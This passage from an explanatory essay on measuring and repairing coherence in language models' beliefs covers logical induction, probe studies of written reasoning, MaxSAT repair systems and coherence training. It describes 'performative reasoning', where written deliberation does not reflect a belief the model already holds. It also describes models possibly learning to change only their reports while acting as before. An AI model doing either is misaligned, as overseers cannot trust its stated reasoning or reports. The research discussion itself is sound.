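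Daniel Garber developed a related idea in 1983 to solve what he called the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity predicts the observed shift, which seemed to support his theory. But if physicists were already certain of the evidence E, conditioning on it could not change their credence in the theory H:

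P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(H)

Garber's answer was that physicists had learned a logical fact, that H entails E. He treated "H entails E" as a separate sentence with its own credence. Suppose a physicist's credence in the theory is 0.2, and she thinks the entailment has a probability of 0.6 if the theory is true and 0.3 if it is false. When she learns that it holds, her credence in the theory rises to

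(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 / 0.36 = 1/3.

Garber's thinker can be unsure whether one sentence entails another, but must follow the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". A thinker who is certain of A and of "if A then B" must be certain of B. So Garber's account covers a model that lacks the belief that A entails B, but not our model, which accepts A and "if A then B" without accepting B.

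### A market in logical sentences

Logical induction, from the 2016 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, is a theory of what credences a reasoner should have in sentences that it hasn't yet proved or disproved. It treats these credences as share prices in a daily market. A share in a sentence works like a ticket in a Dutch book argument, which pays a fixed amount if the sentence is true.

A slow process of deduction runs alongside the market and adds newly proved sentences to a list each day. Traders are computer programs that choose what to buy and sell based on the prices so far. Each must compute its trades for day n in time polynomial in n, a standard criterion for efficient computation.

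Some sentences are never proved or refuted, so it isn't obvious how to value traders' shares in them. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if shares paid out only on proof, their prices would measure whether sentences are provable. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's shares under every assignment of truth values that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the proved sentences true. At first, many of these assignments are impossible in ways that nobody has yet discovered. Later proofs rule them out, so the theory doesn't need to specify in advance which impossibilities are obvious.

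A trader *exploits* the market if it can make unlimited gains while risking a limited amount, meaning that the value of its holdings has a lower limit but no upper limit across all days and all the assignments still open on each day. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 0.5 every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the proof appears, each share is worth 1, so the trader gains 0.5 a day forever.

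A trader can also profit from sentences that are never settled. Suppose it buys ten shares of P at 0.20 and ten of Q at 0.30, for 5 in total. If a proof of "P or Q" appears, these shares are worth at least 10 in every remaining assignment, even if neither P nor Q is provable.

A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits it, and the reasoner behind it is then called a logical inductor. The criterion is weaker than the requirement to avoid Dutch books, because it only rules out unlimited losses to traders who compute efficiently.

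Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the criterion. Their algorithm limits each trader's budget, combines the traders into one, and searches each day for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because each trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. A trader that buys when the price is low and sells when it is high must therefore do neither at some price in between.

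### Coherent in the limit, perhaps incoherent today

The price of every sentence in a logical inductor's market eventually settles. If it swung back and forth forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high.

The settled prices are also coherent. Suppose that P and Q can't both be true, but the settled price of "P or Q" is 0.1 more than the prices of P and Q together. A trader could wait for the proof that P and Q exclude each other and for the prices to settle, then sell "P or Q" and buy both P and Q every day. The shares would cancel out in every remaining assignment, and the trader would keep about 0.1 a day. No such trader can exist, so the settled prices must add up.

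Logical inductors also learn to respect many relationships between sentences well before they can determine whether those sentences are true. For example, if a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, a logical inductor learns to give the three possible outputs for input n probabilities that sum to nearly 1 by day n, even if running the program would take far longer. Those probabilities can still be far from the truth.

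But Garrabrant and colleagues set no limit on how long this learning takes. They also proved that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. Someone could set every price on day 23 to zero, so that the prices of each statement and its negation sum to 0 instead of 1, and the market would still meet the criterion. This is because a trader can gain only a finite amount from a finite number of bad days, and exploiting the market requires unlimited gains.

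A model can therefore be incoherent at a particular time and still reason well, at least by this criterion. The four readings about the bridge could be a logical inductor's prices on one day. But so could any four readings, including those of a model that reasons terribly, so this is a weak defence of the model that produced them.

A long pattern of incoherence is more informative. Suppose a researcher asks a model about many bridges, and each time it assigns 0.8 to a statement and 0.4 to its negation. A trader could gain 0.2 on every bridge. A logical inductor would eventually correct this, because a program can easily list pairs of statements and their negations, and the inductor's probabilities for such pairs come to sum to nearly 1. Persistent incoherence between simply related statements is therefore stronger evidence of poor reasoning than scattered incoherence between statements whose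 connection is hard to find.

### Why the criterion may not apply to trained networks

The criterion applies to an infinite sequence of price lists, produced by a reasoner that has more computing power each day. A network with fixed weights that answers immediately gives the same prices every time. If it prices a sentence at 0.8 and its negation at 0.4, a trader can repeat the same profitable trade forever.

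Such a network can't meet the criterion for arithmetic even if researchers remove every inconsistency they find. Its prices never change, so they are already the settled prices. They would therefore have to be 1 for every provable sentence and 0 for every refutable one, which no computer program can achieve for all of arithmetic.

A model that reasons for longer and longer, or a series of newer and newer models, is a better candidate for a logical inductor. But nobody has proved that training produces one. Pre-training rewards accurate prediction of text, and a model with a low average error can still make large errors on some rare kind of sentence, which a trader could exploit. Experiments can't settle the matter either, because any finite set of answers is consistent with both meeting and failing the criterion.

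Some evidence suggests that models become more coherent with more computation. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues, which found that language models often violated the standard axioms of rational preference, but that models using more reasoning tokens complied substantially better. Those axioms concern choices, not credences in logically related statements, and the improvement doesn't imply that unlimited computation would make the answers fully coherent.

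Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it uses resources inefficiently. They also don't claim that it handles the problem of old evidence well, the problem Garber set out to solve.

### Before or after the model computes

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a long sum of the form "1 + 1 + … + 1", where most people have to stop and count the ones to tell whether it is even. Their theory has a reasoner write down its credences each day, to separate what it already knows from what it could work out. Researchers can similarly take readings at successive points in a language model's written reasoning.

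Parikh traces the puzzle about which moment counts to Plato's *Meno*. Socrates asks a boy for the side of a square with twice the area of a square whose side is 2. The boy suggests 4, which gives an area of 16, and then 3, which gives 9. After more questions he agrees that the diagonal of the first square is the answer, and Socrates concludes that the boy had the right notions in him all along. Parikh instead describes the boy's beliefs as incoherent and incomplete at first, and says that by the end he endorsed a sentence he had not endorsed before.

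Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied when an answer first becomes readable during written reasoning. They used two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recalling facts, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that usually need several steps. At many points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

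- A probe read the model's activations up to that point.
- The researchers cut off the reasoning and made the model answer immediately.
- A separate language model, the monitor, read the text so far and judged whether it had committed to an answer.

Linear probes, which read one token at a time, did little better than chance. Boppana and colleagues succeeded with attention probes, which combine information from tokens across the reasoning and learn how much weight to give each one. A researcher who tried only linear probes might have concluded that the model had no belief until the end of its reasoning.

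On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA, all three began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared the two patterns by measuring the difference between the rates at which the accuracies rose. A difference near zero means that accuracy from the written text and from the other method rose at about the same rate.

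| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

In one of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses, about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence in the final answer was over 90% from the first step. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

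On questions like this, it makes sense to attribute the belief to the model before it writes anything. On the harder questions, the model showed little sign of a settled answer at the start, so it makes more sense to say that it formed the belief as it reasoned. It may have believed the premises all along, in which case its beliefs were at first incomplete in Parikh's sense. Probes on smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 were less accurate at the beginning of the same MMLU questions, so a question that one model answers from memory may take another model several steps.

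Boppana and colleagues trained the probes to predict which answer the model would give, so a probe that predicts the final answer early may be detecting a slight initial leaning rather than a belief. This is less likely on MMLU, where the model itself gives the same answer when forced to stop early. The study didn't test logically related statements, so it doesn't show whether readings for A, "if A then B" and B become more coherent as a model reasons.

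The text doesn't reliably show when a belief changes. Boppana and colleagues counted the points where the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to MMLU questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These responses had 0.020 such points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others, so an expression of doubt often reflects real uncertainty. But the order of events was inconsistent. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 tended to reconsider after the probe's reading shifted, while GPT-OSS tended to change course before a shift.

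Reasoning can also remove a belief. When DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in an answer that would have been right in Python 2 rose to 90%. At step 38 the model compared the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Steps of deduction only add conclusions, so indexing beliefs by step can describe reasoning like this only if it also allows beliefs to be withdrawn.

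For our model, a researcher could report that its credence in B was 0.5 when it answered at once and 0.9 after one line of reasoning. The first figure helps predict what a system will do if it has to act immediately, and the second what it will do if it reasons first.

Logical induction also suggests a test of whether the earlier credence was reasonable. A logical inductor learns not to expect its credences to move in a particular direction as it thinks longer. Suppose the researcher repeats the experiment with many bridges, and the model's credence in B starts at 0.5 each time. If reasoning raises it to 0.9 for half the bridges and lowers it to 0.1 for the rest, 0.5 was a sensible credence before the model reasoned. If the credence rises to 0.9 almost every time, the change was predictable, and the model should have started higher.

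## Repairing the readings into one consistent set

A heritage office that uses a language model to fill in a register of bridges needs one consistent set of answers, however the model organises its beliefs. It can't record that a bridge opened before 1900, that it carries trains, and that those two statements aren't both true. We can describe such a conflict using fragments or impossible worlds, but removing it requires changing at least one reading, and the changed set may no longer describe the model.

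### The cheapest set of changes

Early repair systems used a satisfiability solver, a program that tries to label statements true or false so that they satisfy a list of logical constraints. In the weighted version, MaxSAT, each broken constraint adds a penalty, and the solver finds the labelling with the lowest total penalty.

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues applied this to Macaw, a question-answering model, in *BeliefBank* (2021). They stored Macaw's yes-or-no answers in a memory outside the model and treated each answer as one more constraint. The solver could overrule an answer, but doing so added a penalty that grew with Macaw's confidence in that answer.

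Macaw, for example, classified a pine as a tree, a plant and a vertebrate. The rules are that trees are plants and that nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Macaw's confidence in the three answers is 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and that the penalty for breaking a rule is 1. The penalty for rejecting an answer is the confidence in it. Keeping all three answers breaks the second rule, for a penalty of 1. Rejecting "plant" means rejecting "tree" as well, for a penalty of 1.8. Rejecting only "vertebrate" has the lowest penalty, 0.8, so the solver rejects that answer.

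Kassner and colleagues tested the method on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 constraints. They picked the implications by hand from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. The solver raised consistency, the share of applicable constraints that the answers satisfied, from 72.5% to 96.0%. It also raised accuracy, measured by F1, from 69.3 to 85.8. F1 combines the share of "true" verdicts that are correct with the share of true statements that are judged true. Adding Macaw's relevant earlier answers to each new question, as well as using the solver, brought F1 to 86.6.

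The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Kassner and colleagues labelled by hand only the statements that no other statement implied, and derived the remaining labels from the constraints. Making the model's answers fit the constraints therefore tends to make them match the labels too. Macaw also answered "yes" far too often, even to the statement that a poodle is a bathroom. It classified about 98% of the true statements as true, but only about 54% of the statements it classified as true were correct. Rules such as "nothing is both a bird and a fish" remove many of the excess yeses. Requiring more confidence before recording a "yes" might also have removed some, but Kassner and colleagues did not include that comparison.

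The solver could also make a correct answer wrong. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Several weak rules linked such properties to being a cat, and together they outweighed the correct answer, so the repaired set included the claim that a rat is a cat.

### Constraints from a second model or from the model itself

Collecting rules by hand is slow. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) presents ConCoRD, a system that instead gets them from a second model, trained to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. In the paper's example, the first model's most likely answer is "Tbilisi" for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The second model detects the contradiction, and the solver changes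 the answer for Afghanistan to the next candidate, Kabul. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much weight the original answers get relative to the detected relations, and its best value varied by task.

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a method that gets the rules from the model being repaired. REFLEX prompts the model for reasons why each candidate answer might be true, checks whether the model accepts those reasons and the step from them to the answer, and then prompts for reasons for the reasons. It also adds the negation of every statement. The resulting graphs averaged more than 350 nodes per question. A MaxSAT solver then changes as few strongly held labels as it can.

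| System | Source of the constraints | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | People, from a database | 72.5% to 96.0% | F1 from 69.3 to 85.8 |
| ConCoRD, with Macaw-Large | A second model | 83.5% to 92.0% | F1 from 83.1 to 91.4 |
| REFLEX, EntailmentBank questions | The model itself | 87.0% to 96.1% | 79.4% to 79.9% |
| REFLEX, OBQA questions | The model itself | 88.2% to 95.9% | 74.0% to 75.0% |
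| REFLEX, QuaRTz questions | The model itself | 85.7% to 96.6% | 80.2% to 80.0% |

Consistency rose by more than seven points in every row, as expected, since the solver was built to raise it. Accuracy rose much less predictably. With REFLEX it hardly changed, although the answer keys for these questions didn't come from the constraints. When Mitchell and colleagues gave their solver BeliefBank's hand-collected rules instead of the detected ones, it turned the same raw answers from Macaw-Large into a set that was more consistent (93.4%) but less accurate (86.2).

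A repair can spread an error as well as correct one. The model behind REFLEX correctly rated as false the claim that river deltas always provide fresh water. But it gave high confidence to two false claims, that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water, so the solver reversed the correct rating. Of 50 questions that REFLEX answered wrongly, Kassner and colleagues attributed about 30% to false beliefs that the solver left in place and about 30% to rules that the model had not produced.

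### Two repairs at the same price

The bridge readings are 0.8 for A, 0.4 for not-A, 0.7 for B and 0.3 for "A and B". If we count readings above 0.5 as beliefs and readings below 0.5 as denials, the model believes A, believes B and denies "A and B". It also denies not-A, which is consistent with believing A.

The penalty for changing a verdict can be the distance of its reading from 0.5. ConCoRD instead scores each labelling by odds. A statement with reading p contributes p/(1 − p) if labelled true and 1 if labelled false, and the best labelling has the largest product of these contributions. A consistent set of verdicts on all four statements corresponds to one of the four possible worlds.

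| World | Changes to the verdicts | Cost by distance | Product of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B are true | Accept "A and B" | 0.2 | 4 |
| Only A is true | Reject B | 0.2 | 4 |
| Only B is true | Reject A, accept not-A | 0.4 | 1.56 |
| Neither is true | Reject A and B, accept not-A | 0.6 | 0.67 |

The first two repairs tie on both scales, because B is exactly as far above 0.5 as "A and B" is below it. A solver will still return one of them, perhaps depending on the order of the statements in its input. A researcher who looks only at the output would see a definite answer about whether the bridge carries trains, with no sign that the opposite answer fit the readings equally well.

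Small decisions by the researcher can break the tie. Suppose we correct for a general lean of 0.1 towards "yes". B falls to 0.6 and "A and B" to 0.2, so rejecting B takes a shift of 0.1 and accepting "A and B" takes a shift of 0.3. The repaired set now includes the belief that the bridge does not carry trains. Suppose instead that we keep the original readings but add the statement "a train crossed the bridge this morning", with a reading of 0.6. Rejecting B now requires rejecting this statement too, for a total shift of 0.3, while accepting "A and B" still takes a shift of 0.2. The repaired set now includes the belief that the bridge carries trains. Both choices are reasonable, and neither is based on new evidence about the bridge.

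### Coherent credences can still give inconsistent beliefs

Repairing the credences first and then reading off the full beliefs does not remove the inconsistency here. The nearest coherent credences by straight-line distance are 0.68 for A, 0.32 for not-A, 0.66 for B and 0.34 for "A and B". At a threshold of 0.5, they give the same verdicts as the original credences. The nearest coherent credences by the other two distance measures also give inconsistent full beliefs.

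This is a small case of the preface paradox, and Adams's rule gives the threshold needed to avoid it. If n statements can't all be true, their uncertainties under any coherent credences add up to at least 1, so at least one statement has an uncertainty of 1/n or more. A model that believes only statements with a credence above 1 − 1/n therefore can't believe all n. For A, B and the denial of "A and B", the threshold must be 2/3. Their repaired credences are 0.68, 0.66 and 0.66, so the model believes only A and suspends judgement on the others. For a book of 200 claims and its preface, the threshold would have to be 200/201, which would leave the author with few beliefs.

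The solvers avoid this by choosing a whole world. However, the repaired credences give a weight of only 0.34 to the world where both statements are true, 0.34 to the world where only A is true, and 0.32 to the world where only B is true. The first two worlds are the tied repairs. Whichever one the solver picks, the chosen set is about twice as likely to contain a mistake as not, by the model's own repaired credences. An office that has to fill in every box of its register may accept that, but suspending judgement on B seems to describe the model's beliefs more faithfully.

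Repairing credences also doesn't reliably produce more correct verdicts, even though the nearest coherent credences always get a better total Brier score. Suppose two wordings of a false statement get readings of 0.9 and 0.3. Averaging them to 0.6 reduces the total squared error from 0.90 to 0.72, but it makes both verdicts wrong, when one had been right. If the statement were true, the same repair would make both right. So this kind of repair adds correct verdicts only if, when two readings conflict, the one farther from 0.5 is usually correct.

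Dragonevskiy tried such a repair on 206 pairs of readings about real facts, from a model he had not yet trained. Reconciling statements with their negations raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2%. Reconciling two phrasings of the same statement lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8%. The extreme reading was apparently more reliable for negations than for rephrasings.

### Training against a bettor

A solver leaves the model as it was, so the next user who asks it directly gets the original contradictions. The alternative is to change the model, but Dragonevskiy argues that better text prediction alone won't make it consistent. Suppose half of the training text comes from writers who assert A and half from writers who deny it, and 70% of each group write in their own characteristic style. A perfect predictor that sees a question in the first style gives A a probability of 0.7, and in the second style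 0.3. A bettor can buy a ticket on A at 0.3, sell it at 0.7, and gain 0.4 whether or not A is true. More data and larger models don't help, because the prediction is already perfect. Style helps predict what a text will say because it is evidence about who wrote it, but a user's phrasing is not evidence about whether A is true.

He therefore trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to answer questions about known facts, and added a penalty equal to a bettor's guaranteed profit. The bettor could exploit inconsistencies between a statement and its negation, or between two phrasings of the same statement. On the first kind of bet, the bridge readings would give the bettor a guaranteed profit of 0.1.

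| Training | Loss on negations (median) | Loss between phrasings (mean) | Correct on new facts | Correct on chains of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55.3% | 73.0% |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% | 94.0% |
| Facts and penalty | 0.003 | 0.043 | 78.9% | 70.4% |
| Facts, penalty and anchor | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% | 91.4% |

The third row comes from an earlier experiment with four training runs, and it doesn't show that the runs differed. One run became coherent and stayed accurate, but in two others the model did no better than chance on the chains of comparisons. Dragonevskiy found that the training had failed in two ways. Sometimes every credence drifted to 0.5, which is coherent but uninformative. Other times the credences were extreme and agreed with one another but no longer matched what was true.

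The anchor in the last row is an additional penalty for inaccurate credences in statements whose truth Dragonevskiy knew. With it, at least eight of ten runs stayed healthy. The anchor accounts for part of the improvement on negations, since it reduced that loss from 0.282 to 0.118 without the bettor. But it did not reduce the disagreement between phrasings, so the bettor seems to be responsible for that improvement. The coherence also carried over, imperfectly, to a new way of expressing negation in a second model, Phi-3.5-mini.

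These are encouraging results from small models. One of four runs on a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen collapsed, though a small follow-up with other settings avoided this. Nobody has peer-reviewed the work, and the plans that Dragonevskiy calls pre-registered were dated files that he kept himself. He says his method doesn't supply knowledge, since "a coherent flat-earther is unexploitable by logical books". The knowledge comes from the anchor. Similarly, in BeliefBank, when a person corrected about six false beliefs after the first tenth of the questions, F1 and consistency each rose by two points beyond the effect of the corrections themselves.

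Matta and colleagues, who made CoherenceBench, presented a related method at ICML 2026 called Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, which penalises a model for being open to Dutch books built from four kinds of logical relation. They report that it made models more coherent than fine-tuning on the Brier score with labelled answers, both on questions like those in training and on different ones. Accuracy training can also improve coherence. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which rewarding a model for correct forecasts reduced its arbitrage violations, although the reward did not measure consistency.

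Matta and colleagues point out that incoherent readings show only that two assumptions can't both be true, namely that the model's beliefs are coherent and that the readings report them faithfully. Training that penalizes incoherent readings can therefore lower the penalty by changing the model's beliefs or by changing only its reports. For example, a model could learn to answer questions about not-A by subtracting its answer about A from 1, while making decisions as before.

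### Labels that predict one another

Consistency can also help to produce training labels where no human knows the answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM. Given a list of unlabelled claims, it searches for labels with a high score on

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of inconsistent pairs)

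The probability of each label comes from a pre-trained model that is given all the other claims and their labels. This part of the score is high if the labels follow a single pattern that the model recognises. It would also be high if every claim had the same label, so the score also needs the second part. The logical rules can be very simple, such as that two different answers to one maths problem can't both be correct. α sets the balance between the two parts.

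The search starts by giving random labels to about eight claims. At each step, the algorithm picks a claim and gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the other labels. If this contradicts an existing label, the algorithm tries every consistent combination for the two claims and keeps the best. It accepts changes that raise the score. To avoid getting stuck, it also sometimes accepts changes that lower the score, but less often as the search continues. BeliefBank sets a fixed penalty for changing each original answer, whereas here an answer is easier to change when the other labels make it seem unlikely.

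Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the labels. Llama 3 models trained this way did as well as models trained on correct labels at judging maths solutions and common misconceptions, and better than models trained on crowdsourced human labels at judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. ICM was about 80% accurate at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with an estimated 60% for people. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored about as well as one trained with human labels, but it was better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

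Logical rules constrain the labels only weakly when the task is to say which of two responses is better. The only rule is that A can't beat B while B beats A, and reversing every verdict would satisfy it equally well. Only the model's sense of "better" can keep the labels the right way round. To show the limits of this, Wen and colleagues tested ICM on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects good poems with the sun.

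*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours across contexts, and treats maximising coherence as a preference for whatever the pre-trained model can describe most briefly. On this account, the labels will be true if truth is the simplest pattern the model can find in the claims.

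Truth is often not the most prominent pattern in the data. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on data like this, including unsupervised probes and a method related to ICM that uses less compute and repeatedly relabels its own examples. One dataset contained political statements that were true or false and, independently, left- or right-leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning, whatever the prompt asked for. Other training sets consisted almost entirely of correct or harmless examples, or mixed maths problems with value judgements that have no correct answer. No method reliably handled any of these difficulties, and combining methods helped only partly. Labels based on political leaning can be very consistent with each other, so a researcher without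 an answer key couldn't tell from their consistency that they didn't track truth.

### What a repaired belief describes

Suppose a solver has broken the tie by rejecting B, and the register now records that the model believes the bridge opened before 1900 and carries no trains. This record could describe what the model believes now, what it would conclude on reflection, or only the logic of whoever wrote the constraints.

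The argument that repaired readings describe the model as it is rests on an analogy with ordinary measurement. A surveyor who measures the angles of a triangular field as 61°, 61° and 61° knows that they should total 180°, and subtracts 1° from each. The adjusted angles are better estimates because the field is a triangle. If a model has one coherent state behind its readings, repairing them removes noise in the same way. Smolin and Wilder's results give this some support, but only for one event at a time. A model's beliefs about logically related statements may themselves be inconsistent.

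Reflection is a better fit when the model itself accepts the rules, as in REFLEX. If it agrees that A and B together imply "A and B", then by its own standards it should give something up when its answers break that rule. Models do sometimes correct themselves when shown their other answers. Macaw first answered that a swallow has gills, then reversed this after a reminder that a swallow is not a fish. But after wrongly answering that a poodle is not a mammal, it also denied that a poodle is a dog. The outcome of reflection can thus depend on which answer comes first, whereas a solver weighs all the answers at once. A model that reflects may also produce a new fact, such as that the railway closed in the 1960s, which no solver can add.

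The case for attributing the repaired beliefs to the constraint writer is strongest where the rules are claims about the world. Both the rule "Animals that catch mice are probably cats" and the verdict that a rat is a cat came from outside Macaw. In both papers, Kassner and colleagues attribute the repaired beliefs to the whole system of model and solver, and for REFLEX they make no claim about how the language model reasons internally. In the bridge example, the rules are pure logic and belong to nobody in particular, but they allow two repairs, and the researcher's choice of penalties or extra statements decides between them.

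The model's behaviour can help to tell these apart. The researcher should look only at statements whose verdict the repair changed, because the raw and repaired beliefs make the same predictions on all the others. If the repair changes 5% of the verdicts, even a very bad repair could look harmless when the results are averaged over all statements.

| What the repaired set describes | Expected result on the changed statements |
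|---|---|
| The model as it is | Repaired beliefs predict immediate decisions better than raw readings do |
| What it would conclude on reflection | Raw readings predict immediate decisions better, but repaired beliefs predict decisions made after reasoning |
| The constraint writer's logic | Repaired beliefs predict neither kind better, and they change when someone else writes an equally correct set of constraints |

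For the bridge, the researcher could ask the model to plan a tour of railway bridges, once with an immediate answer and once after it has considered its four verdicts together. Repeating this for many bridges with similar conflicts would show whether the model tends to act as if it had given up B. The comparison between repaired and raw readings needs a control, because a repaired reading draws on several raw ones and could predict better just by averaging out noise. The researcher could average the same number of readings without any logical rules, for example from several wordings of the question about B, to measure how much the rules improve the predictions. As a second control, the researcher could repair the readings with a false rule, such as "no bridge that opened before 1900 carries trains". The solver will make the answers consistent with that rule too, so if the repaired beliefs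 predict decisions equally well under it, the researcher has learned nothing about the model from the true rule.

Trained models need to be compared with their untrained versions, because the repaired set may be true only of the model after training. Dragonevskiy tested his models with further questions, including chains of comparisons. Asking the trained and untrained versions to plan the same tour would show whether the penalty had changed what the model acts on or only how it answers.
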